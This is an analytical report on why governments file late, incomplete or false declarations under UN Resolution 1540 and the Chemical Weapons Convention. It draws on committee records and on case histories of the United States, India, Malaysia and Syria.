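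### Who fills in the fields

The 1540 Committee's Group of Experts, specialists who work for it under contract, prepares the entries in each government's matrix, rather than the government itself. In the 2014–2015 update, the experts revised all the matrices, one of the Committee's working groups reviewed them, and the Committee sent the drafts to governments for comment. It then approved and published them in December 2015 and April 2016. The Committee explains on its matrix page that an X in a field shows only what the Committee itself considers to be the case.

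The experts took some of the measures from national reports, but the 1540 Committee wrote in 2016 that they increasingly had to rely on official information in the public domain and on what governments had given to other international organisations. An expert might, for example, find a country's penal code on a ministry's website and enter the relevant article in that country's matrix without anyone in its government writing to the Committee. The Committee keeps a matrix for each of the 193 UN member states, including those that have never reported.

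So the total can change without any country changing its law. Some of the measures that the experts added in 2016 came from pre-2010 laws that earlier matrices had missed. Meanwhile, the number of states with rules on accounting for the production and use of biological materials fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016, and the Committee attributed the overall decline in biological security measures to a stricter reading of the laws. The number with controls on brokers who arrange deals in chemical weapons materials fell from 78 to 68. The rise from 41% to 48% is therefore the net effect of new laws, better searching and stricter reading.

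Desk research may well be a more reliable guide to what the law is than a government's own account, which could be out of date or too generous. But desk research is much less useful as evidence that a government can report. Even some national reports are partly the Committee's work, since its experts helped draft reports for Congo, Malawi and Zambia.

The Committee completed another comprehensive review in 2022, so the 2016 figures are no longer the latest. According to UNICRI, the 2022 review found that full implementation was still a long-term task and that financial and technical constraints were among the obstacles. The next review is due before December 2027, and the Committee has begun to update the matrices for it. It asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

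### Updates, contacts and action plans

Governments have sent the Committee few updates since the first wave of reports, and no rule requires them to. By August 2025 the total number of first and additional reports had reached 539, which was 109 more than in April 2016. Nine of the 109 were first reports, so all UN members together sent about 100 updates in just over nine years, or about 11 a year. Only two governments sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025, according to the 1540 Committee.

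Governments have been more willing to name a contact person. The Committee had national points of contact for 66 states in 2013, 94 in 2016, 137 in 2022 and 157 by March 2026. The other 36 states have none. Only eight states have never filed a report, so at least 28 of those 36 have filed one but named nobody to answer the Committee's questions about it.

The list of contacts also needs constant upkeep because officials leave their posts. In 2024 the 1540 Committee pressed governments to check their entries, and 42 named or updated a contact, nine of them for the first time. In November 2025 the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reported that 20 governments had done so that year, only one of them for the first time. Naming a contact is a small step, like naming a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it does not show that the person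 has staff or any power over other ministries.

Voluntary action plans take more work, and fewer governments have written one. The first government sent its plan in 2007. By April 2016, 23 countries had sent plans, 13 of them in the region covered by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which helped its members draft theirs. By October 2025 the Committee had received 48 plans and updates from 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's members.

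The 1540 Committee (2016) noted in a background paper that, to prepare a plan, a government has to involve every ministry and agency with a role in the resolution. UNODA reports that Costa Rica held a first workshop in August 2025 and a second in April 2026, when the foreign ministry brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. After the second workshop, Costa Rica was still developing its plan. The plan will set out what the government intends to do, so it cannot count as evidence of measures in force. But the meetings may be useful because officials who must later report together have now met.

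### Comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest parallel to a 1540 report is an Article VII submission to the OPCW, because in both a government describes its laws. Nearly every government has now filed under each system, with 185 first reports under the resolution and 184 submissions under the treaty, but many of the required laws are still missing in both. Governments filed sooner under the resolution. At least three-quarters of UN members had filed a 1540 report about four years after the deadline, while the treaty's parties were still short of that share after ten years.

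Far fewer governments file annual chemical declarations than have reported to the 1540 Committee, but the OPCW can check the declarations against trading partners' figures and by inspection, so it knows that many are wrong. The 1540 Committee cannot calculate an error rate, because governments do not send it quantities it could compare, and it visits a country only when the government invites it. If a government leaves a statute out of its report, the Committee's experts can often find it online, but they could not look up there how much of a chemical a factory made last year.

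## The reasons governments and secretariats give

Filing records show which governments have fallen behind but not why. Governments' own explanations have become public mainly through OPCW summaries of what its members have told it and through diplomats' speeches at the United Nations. Most concern capacity: too few trained people, too little time in parliament and poor records. These explanations are probably true but incomplete. They don't cover governments that never gave one, and they probably understate how much depends on whether a minister wants the necessary law passed.

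### What the OPCW has heard about missing laws

In October 2003 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a plan of action that gave every member until November 2005 to pass the necessary laws. Shortly before that deadline, 115 of the 174 parties still lacked a complete law, and the OPCW gave several reasons. Many governments had needed to build support at home and teach their ministries what the treaty required before they could start drafting. Some had no experienced drafters, or their drafters had no time. Wars and economic or political trouble had kept others from starting, and elections had forced some to resubmit or rewrite their bills.

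The OPCW also said that in many countries the cabinet must approve the drafting of a bill before it begins. Government lawyers then write the text on instructions from the responsible ministry, and other ministries comment on it before it goes to parliament, where it competes for time with everything else on the agenda. The queue of bills is longest in countries in the middle of wider reforms.

The OPCW had been blunter in March 2004, in an unpublished report to its Executive Council. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, summarised the report while a Harvard Sussex Program researcher at the OPCW. Its reasons included a failure to give the treaty's requirements priority. The published list of 2005 mentioned this only indirectly, as competition for parliamentary time. By 2025 the OPCW was saying openly that some countries considered the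 legislation a lower priority than other pressing issues.

| Reason | OPCW list, 2005 | OPCW list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Governments had to inform ministries and win support before drafting | Those involved may lack awareness, agreement or coordination |
| Expertise | No experienced drafters, or drafters with no time | A few countries lack the expertise to prepare a draft |
| Elections | Changes of government delayed bills or sent them back | New policymakers need to hear the case for the law again |
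| Priority | Bills competed for parliamentary time | Some countries put other issues first |
| Staff and records | Shortages of people and money | Frequent staff turnover and poor record-keeping |
| Conflict and economic trouble | Kept some governments from starting | Not listed |

Most of the reasons have stayed the same for twenty years. The main change is that by 2025 some offices had learned what the treaty required and then lost that knowledge when staff left, whereas in 2005 officials were still learning it. Some National Authorities cannot give the OPCW a full account of their country's laws, because other ministries may not tell them when a law changes. Conflict is no longer on the list of reasons, but this probably reflects the list's wording more than any change in conditions, since Libya, Somalia and Syria are among the 27 countries that have reported no implementing law.

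Neither list gives the number of governments behind each reason, and both explain why laws are missing rather than why declarations are late. In August 2004 the OPCW's legal office sent governments a questionnaire on their chemical trade rules, which Spence reports was meant to find out what kept them from submitting accurate figures in their declarations. Neither list answers that question. Governments rarely volunteer an explanation, and only three warned the OPCW of difficulties before the March 2026 deadline.

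### Whether the Security Council could legislate for everyone

Resolution 1540 drew an objection that seldom arises with a treaty, because it bound governments that had not all agreed to it. Fifty-one delegations spoke at the open meeting on 22 April 2004, before the vote. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004), Pakistan objected that the Council was imposing obligations that national legislatures had not freely accepted. Pakistan also argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states held vetoes was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation.

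Others made related points, according to *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, the United Nations' summary of the day's speeches. India feared that the Council's growing legislative role would upset its balance with the General Assembly. Indonesia said that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and Iran and Egypt argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate. Brazil supported the aim but wanted the text to respect the independence of national congresses.

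The sponsors mainly answered that the matter was urgent. The United States called the resolution the fastest way to meet the threat, and the United Kingdom said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore, which was not a sponsor, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but warned that negotiations could take years. France answered the complaint about sovereignty by saying that the Council would set the goals and leave each state to choose its own penalties and regulations. Some supporters conceded part of the objection. Spain accepted that the Council was legislating for the whole international community and therefore preferred a consensus, while Switzerland thought such a role acceptable only in exceptional circumstances.

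The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) records that the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, so Pakistan, Algeria and Brazil voted for a text whose legal basis they had questioned. Pakistan had already told the Council that it could readily do what the main paragraphs required. It objected to the Council's authority, but that did not make it unable or unwilling to comply.

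Doubts of this kind cannot have stopped many governments from filing a first report, because 176 had filed one by April 2016. The doubts may have led some governments to write short reports or send no updates, but an overworked foreign ministry would have done the same.

The British delegation also argued that a binding decision would give governments more authority to introduce strong measures at home. The 1540 matrices of 2016 give this argument little support, because governments had done best where a treaty already required a law. However, the treaties had also had more time to take effect.

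### Several committees at once

Small states complain of what diplomats call reporting fatigue, because the same few officials must report to several UN bodies. By 2004 the Security Council already had a Counter-Terrorism Committee, which collected reports under Resolution 1373 of 2001, and a committee on sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban, known as the 1267 Committee. Egypt asked how the new 1540 Committee would relate to both. France reported that many countries considered the proposed timetable for reports too short.

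Spain told the UN Security Council that most missions in New York could not process all the incoming reports alone, so the new committee would need experts. The committee got them. Governments that had to write the reports could ask for help, but the resolution did not guarantee it.

The governments most likely to feel this burden hardly took part in the debate. No Pacific island state spoke, and Cuba was the only Caribbean state that did. Seven African governments spoke, including South Africa, which asked for a practical text that was easy to implement. Most of the governments that had not filed a first report by 2016 were African.

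Reporting fatigue would explain why governments have sent the 1540 Committee so few updates. But updates are voluntary, so governments with plenty of staff may also have stopped once they had filed. A better test would be whether the governments that owe the most reports to other UN bodies also stopped reporting to the 1540 Committee.

### Five causes

The explanations can be sorted into five causes, and a single country may have several of them.

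*No legal power to collect* means the responsible office cannot compel companies or other ministries to give it the information it must report. In 2005 the OPCW found that some National Authorities were provisional, pending a law to settle their structure, and that some of these lacked the legal authority to do everything the convention required. That year only 67 of the 174 parties could punish a failure to supply data for declarations.

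*Too few staff* means an office may have the power to ask for information but lacks the people, or people with the right knowledge, to gather and send it. São Tomé and Príncipe may be an example. It did not answer the OPCW's written request for an update in 2025, but it supplied the information when OPCW staff consulted it, and it sent the text of its laws for the first time. But Luxembourg also left the request unanswered and gave its update in consultations, so an unanswered request is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

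*Low priority* means that a government could do the work, but its ministers and parliament spend their time on other things. The OPCW gives this as the continuing difficulty in Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, the only Western parties without complete basic laws. All three are rich, and Iceland and San Marino have reported draft legislation. The three countries' small administrations may also be part of the problem, though all three replied to the OPCW in 2025.

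*Doubt about legitimacy* means that a government questions an international body's right to impose the duty, as Pakistan did in a speech in April 2004. The objection is much weaker under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its parties chose to join.

*Nothing to declare* means a country has no activity that it must report. Under the convention, this can be a complete answer. Spence reports that by October 2004 few governments had sent initial declarations about their chemical industry, but it was unclear how many of the others had nothing to declare. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have the laws whether or not it has a weapons industry, so having nothing to declare is not an answer there. The Philippines told the Council in 2004 that it had "nothing to proliferate" yet would bear the same obligations as countries that could make such weapons. It thought most UN members were in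 the same position. A government that sees the duty this way is likely to give it low priority, so it can be hard to tell whether low priority or having nothing to declare is the cause.

Understaffing and low priority also overlap as explanations, because a government decides how many people its National Authority employs. An office may have only one official because the country's civil service is very small or because the finance ministry preferred to fund posts elsewhere.

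Deliberate concealment is separate from these five causes. A government that conceals knows what it should declare and withholds it, as Syria did with parts of its chemical weapons programme. No government would give this as its reason, so a list compiled from what governments say could not include it. To officials in The Hague, though, concealment can look like any of the five.

### How far to trust the explanations

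Governments have an incentive to blame a lack of capacity. A government that reports a shortage of lawyers may receive an offer of training, whereas one that admits giving the treaty low priority can expect pressure from other parties. The OPCW also has reason to be tactful, since it depends on these governments for information. It had little to gain from its 2025 statement about low priority, which makes that statement more credible than its statements about expertise.

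The governments furthest behind also say the least. In 2025, nine of the 27 without a reported law replied. By the end of August 2004, ten months into the plan of action, 20 parties had taken none of the steps it required, according to Spence. A year later the OPCW wrote that some of the governments with little or no progress had given reasons and others had "remained silent". Both lists of reasons therefore describe mainly the governments willing to talk. If the silent ones differ, they are probably less interested in the treaty, although a government in the middle of a civil war may be silent because it has nobody available to reply.

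Draft laws are better evidence, because they do not depend on the reason a government chooses to give. Almost all of the 27 have reported a draft at some point, and some governments say that theirs has been stalled for years. The OPCW has long supplied model laws and commented on texts, so a draft does not prove local skill. But if a government can get a first draft from the OPCW on request, a shortage of drafters is a poor explanation for a twenty-year delay.

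Of the 27 parties that still have not reported any measures, 20 were already on the OPCW's October 2005 list of 69 such parties. Six of the other seven joined the convention after 2005. The remaining 49 parties on the 2005 list have since reported at least part of the basic law. Burundi, Kiribati, Nauru and Yemen are among them, and all four now have complete basic laws on record. Being poor, very small or at war makes legislation harder, but it has not always prevented it.

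Political will may not be all that the 20 lacked. Someone still has to take a finished draft through the other ministries, answer questions and get it onto the parliamentary agenda, which the OPCW describes as the National Authority's job. If that office has a single official who is replaced every two years, a bill can stall even when nobody opposes it. The drafts make lack of drafting skill an unlikely main cause, but they don't show whether the bills were a low priority or the office was too weak to push them through.

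The OPCW's experience in 2005 suggests that a lack of political attention was at least part of the problem. It reported that the plan of action had increased the attention that bills received, particularly in some cases where other governments had made formal diplomatic approaches or the Director-General had intervened personally. This pressure did not give countries more drafters or more parliamentary time.

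## Country histories: the United States, India, Malaysia and Syria

The history of a single country can link a reason to a particular delay, because it shows which step the government was stuck on and for how long. The OPCW's lists of reasons do not make that link. The United States had money, lawyers and a chemical industry that supported the treaty, but it still sent its first industrial declaration almost three years late. India passed a law but did not bring it into force for nearly five years. Malaysia wrote an export law to keep weapons materials out of the wrong hands and later applied it to AI chips. Syria declared its chemical weapons on time, but the declaration was false.

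Each of these four histories separates things that the filing records lump together, but the countries are not a representative sample. None is a very small state or lacks a chemical industry, so they are a poor guide to the governments that have never filed anything. The cases can show that a cause exists and how it works, but not how common it is or whether the United States would have filed on time if Congress had acted sooner.

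### The United States, 1997 to 2000

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate took four years to approve it. Committees held 13 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003), and supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure they would win. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. The government ratified it the next day, four days before the treaty entered into force.

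Several other governments ratified just as late. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000) lists twelve ratifications between 25 and 28 April 1997, including China's and South Korea's. All twelve governments had until the end of May to declare their chemical plants.

The American declaration was due on 29 May 1997, because the treaty allows 30 days after entry into force. The deadline tables in *Declarations*, published by India's National Authority (NACWC), give the same limit for every category of plant. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* puts the deadline in July 1997, three months after entry into force. That figure may come from the 90-day limit for annual declarations, which is a separate duty.

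| Step | Date | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration due | 29 May 1997 | 1 |
| Implementing act becomes law | 21 October 1998 | 18 |
| Executive order assigns the work to departments | 25 June 1999 | 26 |
| Commerce Department publishes draft regulations | 21 July 1999 | 27 |
| Regulations take effect | 30 December 1999 | 32 |
| Companies' declarations due at the Commerce Department | 30 March 2000 | 35 |
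| OPCW has the first industrial declarations | by 8 May 2000 | 36 |

Congress used up the first 18 months, and the executive branch took another 18 after the law had passed.

On 23 May 1997, six days before the declaration was due, the Senate unanimously passed a bill giving the government power to collect data from companies. The House did not pass that bill on its own. Its text was later attached to the Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act, which would have punished foreign companies that helped Iran to build missiles. The Clinton administration had repeatedly threatened to veto that act. The Senate passed the combined bill in May 1998 by 90 votes to 4 and the House passed it in June by 392 to 22, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*.

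On 23 June 1998, President Clinton vetoed the sanctions bill to which Congress had attached the chemical weapons act. He objected mainly to the sanctions, which he thought would punish companies on too little evidence. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998), he also called the attachment disappointing, admitted that the United States had not yet fully carried out its obligations, and asked for the act as a separate bill. Until the act became law, the government could not declare activities at commercial plants (Arms Control Association, *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision*, 1998).

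Congress never passed a separate bill. In October 1998 the House put the Senate's text of May 1997, unamended, into a large spending act, which became law that month. Leklem (1998), in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, blamed the delay on the Senate, which did take up the combined bill six months after the House first passed it in November 1997. But the Senate had already approved the chemical weapons text in May 1997, and the House had not passed it as a separate bill.

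There is little sign that anyone was trying to stop the bill. Clinton said it had strong support in both parties, and the main chemical and pharmaceutical trade associations had supported ratification. Some of the treaty's supporters disliked parts of the text. One clause let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and another kept samples from leaving the country. OPCW officials thought both violated the treaty. These supporters had hoped to settle the matter in negotiations between the two chambers, but after seventeen months the Senate's text became law unchanged. The most likely explanation for the delay is that the bill was nobody's first priority and had to wait until it could be passed as part of a larger one.

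The second 18 months are harder to explain from the public record. The act gave the government power to demand information, but the president still had to decide which department would use it. Clinton's order came eight months later, making the State Department the National Authority and assigning the Commerce Department to write rules for industry. The Arms Control Association blamed the delay on "bureaucratic wrangling" between agencies but didn't say what they disagreed about.

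Writing the rules took another six months, and some of that time went to substantive work. The Commerce Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) responded to comments from 18 companies and other respondents. One wanted a list of every chemical covered, by registry number. The department answered that there were at least 25,000, with more appearing daily, and that a qualified chemist could tell from the schedules whether a product was covered. A company that was unsure could ask the department to decide.

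The delay also made the first filing larger. Companies that had handled more than the threshold quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical in any year from 1994 to 1996 had to supply figures for all three years. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the initial declaration covered 1996. Initial declarations were due on 30 March 2000, along with annual declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999. A firm might have had to reconstruct six years of production figures, some from before the United States ratified the treaty.

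The department had not finished the declaration when the first inspectors were due. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), issued on 8 May, announced that the OPCW now had information on 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals. The department was still processing an estimated 475 sites that made ordinary organic chemicals. Most of the plants were therefore still missing from the declaration four months after the regulations appeared in December 1999, the point at which the Arms Control Association counted American non-compliance as over.

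### Inspections moved to other countries

The American delay also led to more inspections in other countries. The OPCW had expected the American declarations sooner and had scheduled inspections in the United States for 1999. When it became clear that these could not happen, it moved some of them to other countries, where governments resented that their factories were being inspected more than American ones. By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 inspections of industrial sites outside the United States, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American companies. An American company could therefore have had its overseas plant inspected while it had no duty to declare its plant at home.

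Even with the regulations in place, the Commerce Department planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, citing a shortage of money and staff and the need to protect trade secrets. It would host one team at a time and never two within a week of each other. It expected 18 American sites to receive their first inspection in 2000. Officials from the Commerce Department, the FBI and a Defense Department agency were to escort every team.

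A small number of early inspections suggested that the industry's main worry about the treaty, the loss of trade secrets, was manageable. *Arms Control* (2000), September testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the first seven companies inspected had generally been able to protect their confidential information.

Lack of resources explains little of the first half of the American delay, since Congress had a finished text within a month of entry into force. Staff shortages may have contributed to the second half. The Commerce Department complained of them, but in connection with hosting inspections rather than writing rules. The size of the American chemical industry made the delay more harmful. Although the United States was only one late filer among more than a hundred parties, its absence kept about 560 sites off the OPCW's list.

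By April 2000 the United States was among the nine governments that had sent the OPCW declarations about chemical weapons. A government can list its own stockpile by giving orders to its army, but it needs a law to list private factories. In the United States, that law also had to specify when inspectors would need a search warrant.

### India's act, in force five years late

India began filing before it had an implementing law. It ratified the treaty in September 1996, nearly eight months before entry into force. A government resolution created its National Authority, the NACWC, on 5 May 1997, six days after the treaty took effect, and placed it in the Cabinet Secretariat, close to the top of the government. India declared its chemical weapons that year. *India Chemical Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives the stockpile as 1,044 tons of mustard gas.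 The NACWC says India made the declaration within the time allowed.

The Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) is dated 26 August 2000, but it lets the government decide when it takes effect. The government brought all but two sections into force on 1 July 2005. A table that dated national laws by the year parliament passed them would therefore put India's power to collect data five years too early.

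Neither the act nor the official list of notices on India Code, the government's online collection of laws, contains a reason for the wait. The government was probably not waiting for detailed rules, because it brought the act into force without them. The general rules date from 2016, and the only rules they replaced were a 2014 set on who could serve as an enforcement officer.

The timing suggests that two deadlines from abroad and related legislation at home may have prompted India to bring the dormant act into force. The notice that set the date appeared on 13 June 2005, five months before the OPCW's action plan required every member to have its laws in place. India had also just adopted a separate act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, dated 6 June 2005, a little over a year after Resolution 1540. This is an inference from the dates, and officials may have had other reasons.

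Before the act took effect in July 2005, India had the NACWC and some older powers. The treaty required members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 29 April 2000, and India wrote the ban into its export and import policy a month earlier, according to the NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The NACWC had no similar power to collect data on factories, so it presumably relied on companies' cooperation and on what other ministries already knew. The act let it demand information from anyone and order a company's electricity or water cut off, and made it an offence to knowingly supply false figures.

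The number of plants India declared suggests that this was not enough. An undated NTI fact sheet gives the contents of an early industry declaration, and the NACWC publishes the figures from 2007 on.

| Type of site | Early declaration (undated) | 2007 | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Schedule 2 | 4 | 24 | 37 | 37 | 36 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
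| Other chemical production facilities | 19 | 360 | 532 | 549 | 602 |
| Total | 54 | 415 | 605 | 622 | 680 |

India had far more than 19 factories making organic chemicals in bulk in the late 1990s. That early figure is undated and could reflect a different way of counting, so it is weak evidence. The later figures are more useful. The number of other chemical production facilities rose by 48% between 2007 and 2010, and then by 3% in the next seven years. Indian industry did not grow that fast and then stop, so it is more likely that the NACWC spent the first years of the act finding plants that had existed all along, and had found most of them by 2010.

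If so, India filed on time but its declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW's records of who filed and when could not have shown the gap. The United States, by contrast, filed no industrial declaration until it could make a nearly complete one. India's approach gave the OPCW something to inspect in the meantime, but it also gave a misleading picture of how many plants there were.

The Government of India's *Section 9 in The Chemical Weapons Convention Rules, 2016* (2016) finally put the companies' timetable in writing. Plants must report by 15 February, which leaves the NACWC about six weeks to check close to 700 sites before the declaration is due in The Hague.

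The most disputed part of the American act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Critics in Washington had warned that other countries would write themselves similar exemptions. India's act, passed less than two years after the American one, lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. India may have arrived at this clause independently, but the critics' concern was reasonable.

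### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act and AI chips

A law written to meet one international duty can help meet another. India's 1540 matrix, on the United Nations website, lists the Chemical Weapons Convention Act among its bans on making chemical weapons, alongside the act of June 2005. Malaysia went further and applied an export law to a product unrelated to the treaty or the resolution.

The border and export controls that Resolution 1540 requires matter in Malaysia because so much cargo changes ships in its ports. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution, and the act took effect in 2011. It requires a permit to export listed "strategic items" or move them through the country, and it regulates brokers who arrange such deals. Under a catch-all clause, an exporter who knows or has reason to suspect that unlisted goods will go to a prohibited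 use must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, effective immediately. The United States had been concerned that such chips were reaching China through third countries. The ministry cited the act's catch-all clause and said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list of strategic items.

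Malaysia did not need a new act of parliament, so it skipped the step that had taken the United States 18 months. The ministry already had a permit system and staff to run it, and exporters knew how to apply. A government that has carried out the export part of Resolution 1540 therefore has some of what it would need to report on trade in chips. In 2016 the 1540 Committee had no record of export licensing in many other countries, so their governments might have no such system to adapt.

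Malaysia could not, however, use the permits to count the AI chips in the country, because they cover only chips that leave or pass through it. A chip that arrives from Taiwan and stays in a data center in Johor needs no export permit, and the 2025 announcement does not cover chips made by companies outside the United States. To declare its data centers, the government would need to question their operators, which is closer to the power that India's National Authority gained in 2005 than to anything in an export law. Malaysia made the change in response to another government's export controls, not a reporting duty, so the case shows that legal powers can be reused but not that a government would reuse them to file a declaration.

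### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It sent its declaration that October, before the treaty's deadline, and listed 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Syria was more punctual and more cooperative over its declared sites than the United States had been in 1997.

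Syria's declaration left out much of the programme. The OPCW had raised 26 questions about gaps and contradictions since 2014 and resolved seven of them by May 2026, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The others concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The OPCW also had information on more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in the programme. That May, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them.

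Doubts about Syria's declaration came from inspections, samples and interviews, and from the continued use of chemical weapons, not from a late or missing filing. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017, which it could hardly have done if Syria had declared and given up everything. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors could not get free access to sites, documents and former weapons scientists until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the new authorities amended the declaration on 15 June 2026, adding facilities, munitions and storage sites.

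Lateness and deceit call for different responses. Every other party could see from the first day that the United States was late, and a law and a set of regulations ended the delay. Help with drafting would not have fixed Syria's declaration, because the government knew what was missing. The two problems can overlap, since a government with something to hide may also find it convenient to file late. Some errors are honest, as India's undercount of its factories probably was, but outsiders may not be able to tell an honest undercount from a deliberate one until someone visits the site.

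Even Syria's amended declaration is not final. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in recognition of its cooperation, while 19 of the 26 questions were still open.

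## Compliance theories and statistical comparisons across countries

Scholars have argued since the 1990s over whether governments usually break treaties by accident, as India probably did when it undercounted its factories, or on purpose, as Syria did when it hid weapons. One side holds that most governments that break treaties lack the means to keep them, so help works better than punishment. The other replies that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties require little, and that more demanding ones need enforcement. Ordinary chemical declarations fit the first view better. Reports on torture, where an honest answer can embarrass a government, tend to fit the second. Many patterns in the filing records fit both views.

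### Breaking a treaty without meaning to

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They concede that neither this assumption nor its rival, that states keep agreements only when it suits them, can be proved, but they defend theirs as more useful to people trying to improve compliance. They argue that governments rarely join treaties that go against their interests, that officials then follow the rules out of habit and a sense of duty, and that deliberate violations are infrequent. They cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign policy in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases where keeping an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt.

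They trace most other failures to unclear rules, weak capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. Unclear rules explain little about late chemical declarations, because the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets its thresholds in kilograms and its deadlines in days. They might explain more under Resolution 1540, which requires governments to adopt effective controls without defining "effective".

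Capacity matters most when a treaty tries to change what private people do. Even the poorest government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as the test ban treaty of 1963 requires. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out because power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to pass a law, write regulations and staff an office to enforce them. Similarly, a government can list its own chemical weapons without a law, but it needs one to list private factories.

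The closest parallel to late chemical filing in *On Compliance* is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer. Its members had to report their consumption of these gases each year. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully done so. The members set up a group of experts, which found that most of the governments that had not reported were in developing countries and could not collect the data without technical help. The finding supports Chayes and Chayes, but these governments had the same incentive to say they lacked expertise as those that explain late filings to the OPCW.

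Part of their argument could also explain why governments fail to comply. They say that officials have little time and save it for urgent matters, so a government will usually follow an existing rule instead of reconsidering it. That reasoning works for a ban, which a government obeys by doing nothing, but doing nothing breaks a duty to pass a law and collect figures from companies. The same shortage of time that keeps states from violating a test ban could leave a chemical weapons bill unpassed for twenty years.

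They still think it is perhaps appropriate to hold a government to account for failing to take the formal legal steps, even allowing for the uncertainties of domestic politics. They are more forgiving about the regulatory system that has to follow, because even rich Western states have struggled to build ones that work. By that standard, the 27 CWC parties with no implementing law on record have a weaker excuse than a party that has a law but whose National Authority cannot find all its factories.

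### Good compliance with easy treaties

Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) published *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* in the same journal. They accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed what followed from it. They compare treaties to school concerts. In their example, a school board member hears few mistakes in the concerts of two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

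To allow for this, they propose measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow treaty is little evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, both gain more from the treaty, but the gain from secretly cheating grows faster. Each country complies only if it would lose at least as much from the other's retaliation as it would gain by cheating. The example assumes that a benefit in the next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now. With two periods of retaliation, a cheat therefore loses about 1.85 times the treaty's one-period benefit, which is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. With permanent retaliation, the cheat loses 19 times the one-period benefit, but even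 that sustains a cut of only about 37%. Any deeper treaty would collapse, even if both governments were honest about their intentions.

Downs and colleagues limited this argument to treaties that make states reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or pollution. A duty to file a form is a different sort of obligation, so applying the theory to it takes some judgement. A government can benefit from filing late by saving work and by keeping information from other states. The benefit of saving work is small, as is the benefit of withholding information about most chemical plants, but the benefit of concealing a weapons programme is large.

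### What each theory implies about late filers

| | If weak capacity is the main cause | If weak incentives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Governments most often late | those with small or new offices | those that lose most by revealing information, or lose nothing by being late |
| Duties most often neglected | those that need new laws and data from private firms | those furthest from what the government would do anyway |
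| Change over time | delays shrink as offices gain experience | delays last until other states make them costly |
| One government under several treaties | similar delays in each | longer delays where the subject is sensitive |

The second row hardly helps distinguish the two theories, because the duties that need the most capacity are usually also the deepest. Almost every CWC party has named a National Authority, but about two-thirds have the full set of basic laws. Under one theory, the gap exists because laws are difficult to draft, and under the other, because naming an office commits a government to nothing. The last row is the most useful because it compares a government with itself.

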